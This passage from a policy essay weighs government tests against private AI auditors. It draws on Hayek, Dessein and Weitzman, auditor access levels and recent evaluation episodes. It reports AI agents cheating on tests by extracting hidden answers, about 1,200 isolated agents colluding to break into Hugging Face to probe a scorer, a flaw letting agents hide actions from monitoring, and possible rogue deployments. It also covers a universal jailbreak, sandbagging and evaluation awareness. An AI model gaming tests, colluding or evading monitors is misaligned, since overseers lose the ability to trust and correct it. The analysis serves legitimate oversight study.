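There are also reasons to raise the figures. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and some of their models may pose no catastrophic risk, for example because they are well behind the leading models and defences have improved. Inflation also gradually pushes smaller companies over the dollar amounts. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill should leave "smaller innovators" free to build technology instead of dealing with red tape. If officials can only raise the figures, they also can't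 use that power to extend the law to companies that Congress never meant to include.

These are good reasons to allow increases, but they don't justify ruling out reductions. The revenue and spending figures already protect small companies. A developer that is over the compute figure but under the dollar amounts mainly has to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Missing a dangerous model would usually do far more harm than requiring that paperwork unnecessarily, yet the official could correct only the unnecessary paperwork. Anthropic's framework suggests reviewing the coverage criteria at least once a year, without restricting the direction of changes, and would use procedural and judicial checks to guard against overreach. The European Commission can also raise or lower its compute threshold.

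The clause may still change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November 2026 and might go ahead without Obernolte. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reporting and AI systems that help build their successors, rather than the thresholds.

### Published tests and secret tests

Regulators could change the tests more often, or keep them secret so that they last longer. Either approach makes it harder for developers to train towards a test, and also makes the results harder to contest.

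The danger of training a model towards a test depends on what the test is for. If a developer trains a model on the published questions that it should refuse, the model can get a perfect score and still answer the same requests when they are reworded. In a dangerous-capability test, by contrast, the developer passes when the model scores low. Suppose the tester publishes the forty networks used to test Heron, and Northway trains Heron to give up on any network that resembles them. Heron may then break into 5% of the published networks but 20% of others. If Heron were accidentally trained on the answers instead, its score would rise and it would look more dangerous than it is.

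A tester can check for this by keeping some networks secret and comparing Heron's success rates on the secret and published ones, but this requires many networks. With 20 of each, Heron might get into 1 published network and 4 secret ones. Even if the two sets were equally hard for it, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about 17% of the time. With 100 of each, a result of 5 published and 20 secret would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

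When a test is secret, fewer people can find its mistakes. Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems private, and it issued the corrected set almost a year after Tier 4 launched. A developer that fails a secret test can't show that a task was broken or that the scorer rejected a correct answer. If the tester also changes the tasks, Northway can't tell whether Heron's successor did worse because it is more dangerous or because this year's networks were easier to break into. A rival that took the test in the spring may also have been given different tasks.

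A reasonable compromise is to publish the risks the test covers, the scoring rules, the test harness, the pass mark and some sample tasks, but keep the scored tasks secret. The tester can reuse some old tasks in each new version to check whether the difficulty has changed. If a developer disputes a result, an independent expert can inspect the tasks in confidence. Developers still get less information than a fully public test would give them, and each appeal takes time. The 180-day wait in the FRONTIER Act involves the same trade-off, because it gives companies fair warning but keeps an outdated threshold in force for another six months.

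### Do auditors update faster?

Private auditors can change their tests faster than regulators because they don't need a vote or a consultation. An auditor that learns a test is flawed can stop using it the next day. The FRONTIER Act would encourage such updates by requiring applicants for an auditor's licence to explain how they will keep their methods current. They could lose the licence if those methods became obsolete.

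But an auditor can replace an outdated test only if a better one exists. Hard tests are slow and expensive to build, because experts have to write the tasks, solve them and check the scoring. METR, an outside evaluator that doesn't have to wait for a legislature, still reached the limit of its tasks. Auditors also draw on many of the same public benchmarks, so their tests can all go out of date together. If each of five auditors has a 30% chance of missing a certain danger and their tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2%. If they all rely on the same test, they either all catch the danger or all miss it, so the chance remains 30%. Competition gives auditors a reason to build new tests only if someone will pay more for a better one, and a developer may prefer an old test that its model passes comfortably.

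Licensing could slow auditors down as well. Under the bill, an applicant must describe its benchmarks and methods in a plan, and the department must find every part adequate. An auditor can lose its licence for departing from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. A cautious auditor might therefore ask for approval before replacing a major test, which would bring back some of the delay that private auditing was supposed to avoid.

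A public body can also update its tests quickly. The UK AI Security Institute can change its hacking tasks or raise the token budget without new legislation, because no statute fixes them. A government can set the acceptable level of risk in law and leave the tasks to whoever runs the test. China's standard already separates the two to some extent, with a fixed pass mark and a question bank that developers should update monthly. However, this means that the company being tested controls the part of the test that changes fastest.

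## Dispersed and central knowledge about AI safety

A developer that writes its own tests usually also knows more about its system than anyone who might check the results. Advocates of private auditing often argue that government agencies can't learn as much as the developer knows. They draw on an older dispute in economics over whether a central authority can gather the knowledge it needs to run an economy.

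### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether one authority or many separate people should decide how a society uses its resources. He thought this depended on which arrangement would make fuller use of what people already know. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good decisions depend on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or who has surplus stock. Many people each have a small part of this knowledge.
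2. Circumstances keep changing, so the knowledge is useful only if somebody acts on it promptly.
3. Much of it can't reach a central authority in usable form. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision.
4. People on the spot also need to know how their choices fit into the wider economy, and prices tell them enough.
5. Decisions should therefore rest with the people on the spot.

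Hayek's example for the fourth step is tin. If a source of supply closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer too, and almost none of these manufacturers need to know why tin became scarcer.

Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge, where he allowed that "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position", although somebody still has to choose the experts. How well his argument applies to AI therefore depends on what kind of knowledge a safety decision needs. The fourth step of his argument also has no obvious counterpart in AI safety, because no market price rises when a model becomes more dangerous.

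### Trial and error, and discovery

Hayek was taking part in the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises had argued around 1920 that a complex economy could not work without market prices. Hayek and Lionel Robbins later added that central planning was impossible in practice because planners would have to solve thousands of simultaneous equations.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. They could start with any prices, raise the prices of goods in short supply, lower the prices of goods in surplus, and repeat. Some thirty years later, Lange wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He admitted that the market could handle some economic processes that were too complex for any computer.

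A fast computer solves a planner's equations but doesn't supply the data for them, and getting the data was Hayek's main concern by 1945. Lange's older method answers this concern better, because planners who adjust prices by trial and error only need to see shortages and surpluses, not what caused them. But the method works because shortages show up quickly. A regulator that adjusted its safety rules by trial and error would need an equally quick sign that a rule was too lax, and with rare catastrophic harms the first sign might be a catastrophe.

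In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek also argued that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. It makes no sense to hold a race if we already know who will win. A government also could not just ask people what they know, because much of their knowledge is an ability to spot opportunities, which they can use only once they learn from the market what others want.

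*Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) names two claims about competition, that it makes the best use of knowledge scattered through society and that it creates new knowledge through innovation. One can be true without the other. For example, five competing auditors might invent better tests than a single agency, yet together know less than the agency does about what goes wrong in hospitals.

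Hayek conceded that nobody can check how well competition works in the cases that matter. If we don't know which facts are out there, we can't count the ones that competition failed to find. We can only compare societies that use competition with those that don't, and he thought history clearly favoured the societies that use it. He accepted that an experimenter could set up an artificial market with all the relevant facts known in advance, but thought the result would be of little interest. Economists have run such experiments anyway. Vernon Smith, who began running laboratory markets in the 1960s, credits Hayek's ideas about competition with helping to justify them in *Discovery processes, science, and ‘knowledge–how’* (2015).

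A government could test AI auditors by planting known faults in a model and recording which auditors find them and at what cost. The results would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant, but they would be better evidence than a general belief in competition.

### The version for AI

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, an early version of the proposal for licensed private regulators, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argue that public regulation is slower than AI development and has far less money for research. They compare the $16.5 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent on research and development in 2017 with the US National Science Foundation's total budget of about $6 billion. They argue that a market would attract money and talent to the problem. In the later version, Hadfield and Clark give the example of a firm that oversees self-driving cars by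 using machine learning on vehicle data to detect risky driving. They doubt that government engineers would have the incentives or support to build such tools.

The budget comparison shows that industry outspends government, but auditors might not, because their research money has to come from fees, investors or donors.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorizes. He argues that a regulator who knows much less than the companies will find it hard not to defer to them. He also objects to giving one agency a monopoly over regulation, since we rarely trust monopolies to supply other valuable goods. He takes no position on which method of oversight is best and wants several to compete.

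Ball also complains that government agencies tend to adopt new technology late, even though overseeing AI will probably require using it. He adds that legislatures underfund even agencies whose work they support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress have often backed the controls, but Ball reports that the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly and relied on outdated computer systems.

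But he doesn't consider hiring a problem unique to government. The British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, recruited capable people despite low pay and slow procedures. This weakens the claim that public bodies can't understand the technology, but it doesn't answer the complaints about money and equipment.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives a different reason for government ignorance, which she calls the "knowledge problem". Most of the knowledge about how AI models work and what they can do is inside private companies, so the problem goes beyond a shortage of expert civil servants. With older technologies, outsiders could usually rely on public science and published patents, or buy the product and take it apart. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, but it can't rebuild a leading AI model, and even university researchers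 can't afford to train one. *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by Fathom, a group that promotes private governance, similarly traces the government's "technical deficit" to its limited access to what AI companies know.

Hadfield is worried about knowledge that a few companies hold and don't share, which is close to the opposite of Hayek's concern, knowledge scattered among millions of people. Letting many people decide helps when each of them knows a little. But if a few companies know most of it and won't share, a private auditor needs access just as much as the regulator does.

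### Who knows what about a model

The knowledge relevant to a safety decision comes from several sources, and they differ a good deal in how widely it is spread.

| Knowledge | Who has it | How widely spread | How a decision-maker could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, training records, internal incidents, usage data | The developer | Concentrated in a few companies | Rights of access, or disclosure with penalties for lying |
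| Failures in a particular workplace or use | Deployers (organizations that put the model to use) and users | Widely dispersed, often unwritten | Channels for complaints and reports |
| Testing methods, comparisons between clients | Auditors | Divided among competing firms | Publication, or permission to share findings |
| Classified information about threats | Government | Concentrated in a few agencies | Security clearances, or tests run by the state |
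| Patterns of incidents across the industry | Nobody, until someone collects the reports | Each developer has a piece | A duty to report to one body |

Northway, which developed Heron, has the model's training record and knows that its engineers switched off a monitor in the spring. It can also see how customers use the model. Hadfield describes how little of this an outsider can learn by prompting a chatbot. An auditor can test whether the chatbot encourages self-harm, but can't tell how often real users raise the subject, which filters shaped the answers, or whether the company later changed the model.

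Most of this information is already in digital records, so Northway could easily send it to a regulator. It withholds the records because they are commercially valuable and might embarrass it. Hayek's third step, that the knowledge can't be passed on, therefore explains little here. It does apply to some of what Northway's engineers know, such as a sense that Heron behaves oddly in certain tests, which they may never have put into words. But leaving decisions to those engineers would mean letting Northway regulate itself.

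Ball acknowledges that because only a few firms build the most advanced systems, the government can keep track of them without a huge increase in its abilities. His stronger argument for private bodies is that developers may be more willing to share sensitive information with a neutral body than with an agency that could use it against them. He cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had arranged for its members to share information. He may well be right, but the public benefits only if the private body can act on what it learns or tell someone who can. A regulator with a legal right to inspect records doesn't need developers to trust it in the same way.

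**Deployers and users.** Hayek's description fits this group best. A nurse may notice that an AI assistant misreads her hospital's abbreviation for a dose. One of Northway's customers may have found the prompt that would raise Heron's count of break-ins from 3 to 12. Thousands of people have observations like these, and they go out of date whenever the model or the workplace changes.

A central pass mark can easily miss dispersed knowledge about AI failures because, like China's 90% mark, it combines many kinds of failure into one figure. Hayek made the same objection to statistics. Private auditors wouldn't automatically do better. An auditor that Northway hires to examine Heron has little reason to talk to the nurse unless its contract or the rules require it. A public hotline might collect more of this knowledge than five competing auditors would.

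An auditor with several clients can see that Northway's monitoring is weaker than its rivals', which Northway may not know. Auditors also know about methods. The argument from discovery is strongest here, because if nobody knows the best method, there is a good case for trying several. Hadfield contrasts AI with medicine, where drug companies can use established science to decide which risks to examine and how to analyse a trial. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, is still largely improvised.

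The case for competition doesn't require the competitors to be private. A state evaluator can also try out methods and is freer to publish them, while a private auditor may keep a good method secret because it brings in clients. Competition helps only if clients can recognize the better method and will pay for it.

Access can also reduce the number of competing auditors. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, points out that a government might require private regulators to meet strict security standards, since they would handle sensitive information about AI systems. Such standards would be expensive to meet and make it harder for new firms to enter, so few auditors might have the deepest access.

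A government intelligence agency might know that a particular criminal group is trying to use AI to attack power stations, and which equipment it plans to target. That would help a tester decide which of Heron's abilities to examine first. The agency could share some of this information with auditors who have security clearance, but probably couldn't share it with every firm that wanted to compete.

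A government can also collect reports from the whole industry. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires serious-incident reports to go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this reporting helps prevent "unknown unknowns", where a model may be dangerous but regulators have no meaningful information about it.

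A calculation shows why it helps to collect incident reports in one place. Suppose ten developers use the same faulty monitoring software, and the fault causes an average of 0.3 incidents a year at each company. One incident looks like bad luck, but anyone who sees two in a year will suspect a common cause. If the incidents occur independently, the chances of seeing at least two in a year are as follows.

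| Who sees the incidents | Expected incidents per year | Chance of seeing at least two |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 0.3 | 4% |
| An auditor with two clients | 0.6 | 12% |
| An auditor with four clients | 1.2 | 34% |
| A body that receives all reports | 3 | 80% |

Having more auditors in the market gives developers more choice but leaves each auditor with fewer incidents to compare. Auditors could pool their reports, but that would create the kind of central body that auditors were meant to replace.

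Hadfield wants a central body as well as competing auditors. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for the most advanced models. As Hadfield describes it, developers would have to disclose how much compute and data they used, how many parameters the model has, what tests they ran and what they know about its risks, but they would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the disclosures confidential and penalize fraudulent or incomplete ones.

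A registry would let officials compare developers, which no single developer can do. If one company reported a dangerous ability that its rivals hadn't yet tested for, officials would know to look for it in other companies' models. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly stop the model's use by suspending its registration. A registry is good at gathering facts that companies have already written down, while competition among auditors may be better at producing tests that nobody has yet thought of.

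### When a better-informed party should decide

A regulator that can't obtain the knowledge itself can still let a better-informed party make the decision, but that party may want something different. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) analyses when a manager should delegate a decision to a subordinate who knows more but has somewhat different aims.

In a simple version of the model, Heron needs *x* weeks of extra work on its safeguards before release. The decision-maker chooses *d* weeks, and the loss to society is (*d* − *x*)<sup>2</sup>, so an error of four weeks is four times as bad as an error of two.

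The regulator doesn't know *x*. It knows the average for similar models and the variance, *s*<sup>2</sup>, of the true figure around that average. Its best choice is the average, which gives an expected loss of *s*<sup>2</sup>.

The better-informed party measures *x* with a random error whose variance is *v*<sup>2</sup>, then shifts the answer by a bias *b* in the direction it prefers. The random errors average out to zero, so the expected loss is *b*<sup>2</sup> + *v*<sup>2</sup>. Delegation is better when

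*b*<sup>2</sup> + *v*<sup>2</sup> < *s*<sup>2</sup>.

Suppose similar models need 20 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of 6. If the regulator requires 20 weeks, its expected loss is 6² = 36. An auditor can measure the right figure with a standard deviation of 3 weeks, but subtracts 4 weeks to please Northway. Delegating to the auditor gives the regulator an expected loss of 4² + 3² = 25, so it should delegate.

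If the regulator lets Northway decide for itself, Northway knows Heron so well that its error is only 1 week, but it is in a hurry and cuts 7 weeks. The expected loss is 49 + 1 = 50. Northway makes the worst decision in this example even though it knows the most, and the regulator would do better to rely on the average.

Nobody has measured *b*, *v* or *s* for AI auditing, so we can't use the model to determine which arrangement is better, but it is useful for working out what would change the answer. Better tests reduce *v*, and rules on auditors' independence may reduce *b*. If the government hires a state evaluator that reduces *s* from 6 weeks to 4, the regulator's expected loss falls to 16, and delegating to the auditor is no longer worthwhile.

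This also makes precise an objection raised in The Dispatch, that private governance would give governments less reason to keep in touch with the technology. Suppose the regulator starts with an *s* of 4 weeks, so that its own decisions have an expected loss of 16. It then hands over to the auditor and lets its own experts go, which raises *s* to 6 and the expected loss of its own decisions to 36. Delegation, with an expected loss of 25, would now look like the right choice, but society would be worse off than before the handover.

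In the model so far, the regulator is unbiased, which Ball would dispute. He expects professions and industries that AI threatens, such as law, health care and the media, to lobby a central regulator for rules that slow AI down. AI companies may push the other way. If the regulator's bias is *r*, its expected loss is *s*<sup>2</sup> + *r*<sup>2</sup>. With *s* at 6 weeks, a regulator that added 4 weeks under pressure would have an expected loss of 52, slightly more than if Northway decided. Ball's argument about lobbying may therefore matter as much as his argument about knowledge.

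A regulator could also ask the better-informed party what it knows and then decide for itself, the alternative Dessein mainly studies. But that party will slant its answer toward the outcome it prefers. Suppose the regulator knows only that *x* is between 0 and 40 weeks, with every value equally likely, and the auditor knows *x* exactly but prefers 4 weeks less. If the regulator believed the auditor's report, the auditor would report 4 weeks too few. If the regulator added 4 weeks to correct for this, the auditor would report 8 weeks too few.

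The auditor can credibly convey only whether *x* is above or below 28 weeks. The regulator would then require 34 weeks if *x* is above 28 and 14 if it is below. When *x* is exactly 28, the auditor wants 24 weeks, which is equally far from both requirements, so it has no reason to lie. The expected loss is about 49, compared with 133 if the regulator doesn't ask and 16 if it delegates. In this version of the model, delegating beats asking whenever the auditor can credibly convey any information.

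That result depends on the regulator being unable to check the answer. If it can inspect logs, repeat the test or punish a false report, shading the answer is riskier, so asking is more useful. A registry that penalizes false disclosure would have this advantage over an informal conversation with a company. The result also treats the auditor's opinion as a single number, but a real audit report contains evidence that a competent official can examine.

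### When to fix a limit

This model's squared loss penalizes a week too much and a week too little equally. That is clearly wrong for some AI risks, and a different idea from economics is more helpful for those.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman compared two ways to control something like pollution when the regulator doesn't know how much it would cost companies to cut it. A tax on each tonne lets companies use what they know about their own costs, but the amount of pollution varies. A fixed limit makes the amount certain but can force companies to make very expensive cuts.

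The better choice depends on two slopes. Let *h* be how fast the harm from one more tonne grows as pollution rises, and *c* how fast the cost of cutting one more tonne grows as companies cut more. Let σ<sup>2</sup> be the variance of the regulator's uncertainty about that cost. In Weitzman's basic model, the expected advantage of the tax over the limit is

σ<sup>2</sup>(*c* − *h*) / (2*c*<sup>2</sup>).

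With σ<sup>2</sup> = 4, *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, the tax is better by 1. If *h* is 3 instead, the limit is better by 4. When harm rises steeply past a certain point, it is worth paying more to be sure of staying below that point.

Weitzman's comparison of taxes and limits applies to AI evaluation only by analogy, since nobody proposes to tax models per unit of danger. The similar choice in AI evaluation is between letting informed parties use their judgement and holding them to a fixed figure. A customer service chatbot that gives slightly more wrong answers does slightly more harm, so an auditor could reasonably weigh that harm against the cost of fixing it. A model that can almost guide an amateur through making a biological weapon may do little harm, but a slightly more capable one could contribute to a mass killing. In that case, the analogy favours a firm limit that an auditor can't relax,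 even for a company with good reasons to hurry.

The analogy with pollution limits also assumes that the regulator can measure what it limits, as it can with tonnes of pollution. A limit on training compute restricts only a proxy for danger, so the danger itself can still vary. To limit measured ability instead, the regulator needs to know roughly where danger starts to rise steeply. The companies may have that knowledge, or nobody may have it yet.

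## What outside auditors can and cannot find

When nobody yet knows where a model becomes dangerous, a fixed test covers only the dangers its designers expected. An outside auditor can change the test during the audit, read the developer's records and question its staff.

### How an open-ended examination works

On the fixed test, Heron broke into 3 of the 40 simulated networks. A tester whose only job is to compare that figure with the pass mark would stop there. An auditor who is free to investigate further might read the records of the 37 failures and notice that Heron often found a way in, then lost track of it as the attempt grew longer. This suggests that Heron's memory is limiting its hacking, and gives the auditor a reason to try the larger budget and better notes. With those changes, Heron breaks into 6 networks.

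The auditor might then ask what would stop a criminal from using Heron this way. Northway's documents describe a monitor that flags suspicious sessions. The auditor asks for the monitor's logs, finds none after the spring, and gets an engineer to explain why. The auditor could not have learned this by counting break-ins.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for cases where a system has changed since someone last examined it. They also warn of related mistakes. An auditor may examine a company's well-guarded public product and miss a riskier version that staff use internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when it has tools and works for hours. A company may protect its public service well but guard the model's files poorly. In each case, the auditor's finding about one part can be true and still mislead readers about the company.

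A new harness can reveal an ability that earlier tests missed. According to OpenAI's playbook, a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed steps, even if it never completes that task in a simpler harness. In OpenAI's tests on its own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 similarly did better with "compaction", a method of keeping relevant information available during a long attempt.

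The playbook also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and Heron succeeds 7.5% of the time, a break-in costs about $670 on average ($50 / 0.075), so a success rate that looks low may not stop a criminal with a few thousand dollars.

One example of open-ended testing is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) examination of GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets a model past its safeguards across many requests. It worked across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer exchanges where the model used tools. The experts had built a custom harness to apply the pattern and preserve it from one turn to the next. Simply putting the same requests to the model would have shown only how well it resists simple prompting.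 AISI is a state evaluator, so a government that finds fixed thresholds too rigid can give its own testers more freedom instead of turning to private auditors.

An auditor can also judge whether a company's argument is sound. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. This finding doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it gives decision-makers a reason not to rely on the company's argument, which a test score could not do.

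### One set of runs, three scores

Cheating affected METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, far more than it had for GPT-5.4. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol on its software tasks than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

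METR estimated the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and the result depended on how it scored the cheating.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the reliable range |

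Suppose Heron attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester leaves out the four tasks where Heron cheated, the rate is three out of six, or 50%.

The 30% is the share of tasks that Heron certainly solved, though it might have solved more if it had not taken shortcuts. The 70% is how often it gets a passing result by any means, which may matter more to someone worried about models ignoring instructions. The 50% is a fair estimate only if the tasks Heron cheated on were about as hard for it as the others.

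When METR left out the cheating, it lost all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Under a fixed limit of 24 hours, the model would have passed on METR's standard scoring and failed on the other two. METR's judgement was more useful than any of those pass-or-fail results, but it relied partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

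### Four levels of access

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take great skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
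| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; incident records; staff from several departments | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring over several years | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
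| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records throughout the company's computing systems; the hardware; facilities, at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Whether outside auditors find a problem depends mainly on whether it is an honest mistake or deliberate deception. Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can catch carelessness, but they assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. Level 1 auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, so one who had only Northway's description of its monitor would probably not discover that it was switched off.

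A level 2 auditor would find the problem if the monitor were in the sample. If Northway had 50 safety controls and the auditor checked 10 at random, the auditor would have an 80% chance of missing the one that was off. An auditor can improve those odds by following up on hints from staff and incident records, which is one reason to have interviews as well as a checklist.

At levels 3 and 4, the auditor no longer assumes good faith. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival countries, such as the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues expect it to require government involvement, partly because some of the necessary information is secret.

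By one very uncertain estimate, a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. A developer that spends billions could afford any of these, so price is probably less of an obstacle than the missing technology and the developer's reluctance to share its secrets.

As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. They usually tested a model once and rarely looked at how the company managed risk. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 and that, with heavy investment, level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

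A few companies have since given auditors deeper access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. The companies also explained how they used and monitored AI internally. One conclusion, reported in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Testing a model after its public release would not have supported this conclusion, because the conclusion depends on what the companies' own staff could detect.

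OpenAI went further in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, who could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some of its technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. Such a flaw is much easier to find with access to the code.

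In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and access to internal tools, but that Anthropic can withhold customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that they have less access than an employee would.

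These arrangements provide much of what level 2 requires, but only at companies that volunteered. None of them reaches level 3, where an auditor could examine any system or decision.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still good, because a model can do damage inside a company months before there is a final version to test.

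### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI investigated the attack and invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood to form their own view. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

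The investigators worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed mainly intended to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI could have reported all this itself, but readers would have had to trust a company with a strong interest in how the incident looked.

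OpenAI set the dates the investigators covered. The scope excluded OpenAI's response and its plans to prevent another attack, and the investigators did not check the claims in its separate report. They had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts, which brought the total to six days. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name.

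Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, or about eight minutes for each of the 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it could not rule out that they had deliberately misled the investigators. It also points out that nobody could have done the work in the time available without the agents.

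METR has called for fuller investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What a second auditor adds

If one auditor finds 20 flaws in Heron, Northway can fix them but has little idea how many remain. A second auditor can help find more flaws and estimate how many are left. Suppose the second auditor, working separately, finds 15 flaws, 10 of which the first auditor also found. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 flaws.

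The overlap also gives an estimate of the total. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here the second auditor found 10 of the first auditor's 20 flaws, or half. If that auditor finds half of all flaws, the 15 on the second list are half of the total, so there are about 30. In general,

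estimated total = (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both.

If one auditor finds 20 flaws, a second finds 15, and 10 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 that neither has found. Chance alone gives the estimate a typical error of three or four flaws.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the second auditor is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first auditor found it. But auditors with similar tools and training tend to find the same flaws. If the overlap were 13 instead of 10, the estimate would fall to 23, even though the true number of flaws had not changed. The auditors would know of 22, so their search would look almost complete.

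A system may also have flaws that neither auditor's tools can reveal. Suppose Heron has 60 flaws, and both auditors' tools can reveal only the same 30. The auditors could find 20 and 15 of those, with 10 in common, and the formula would again give 30 because the other 30 flaws would not affect the calculation.

AI auditors are likely to share tools, and OpenAI's request for a baseline run in Codex makes evaluators more alike. A capture-recapture estimate is therefore usually best read as a minimum. It can be too high if the auditors divide the work, for example if one looks mainly for hacking risks and the other for biological ones. If they found only 3 flaws in common, the estimate would be 100.

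A developer or regulator that wants a second opinion should look for an auditor with different methods, even a somewhat less skilled one. Brundage and colleagues include this in level 4, which calls for several teams that do not depend on the same tools or sources.

### Models that recognize a test

Even auditors with very different methods can make the same mistake if a model recognizes when it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", and behaves differently as a result. A related danger is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for instance because a high score might delay its release.

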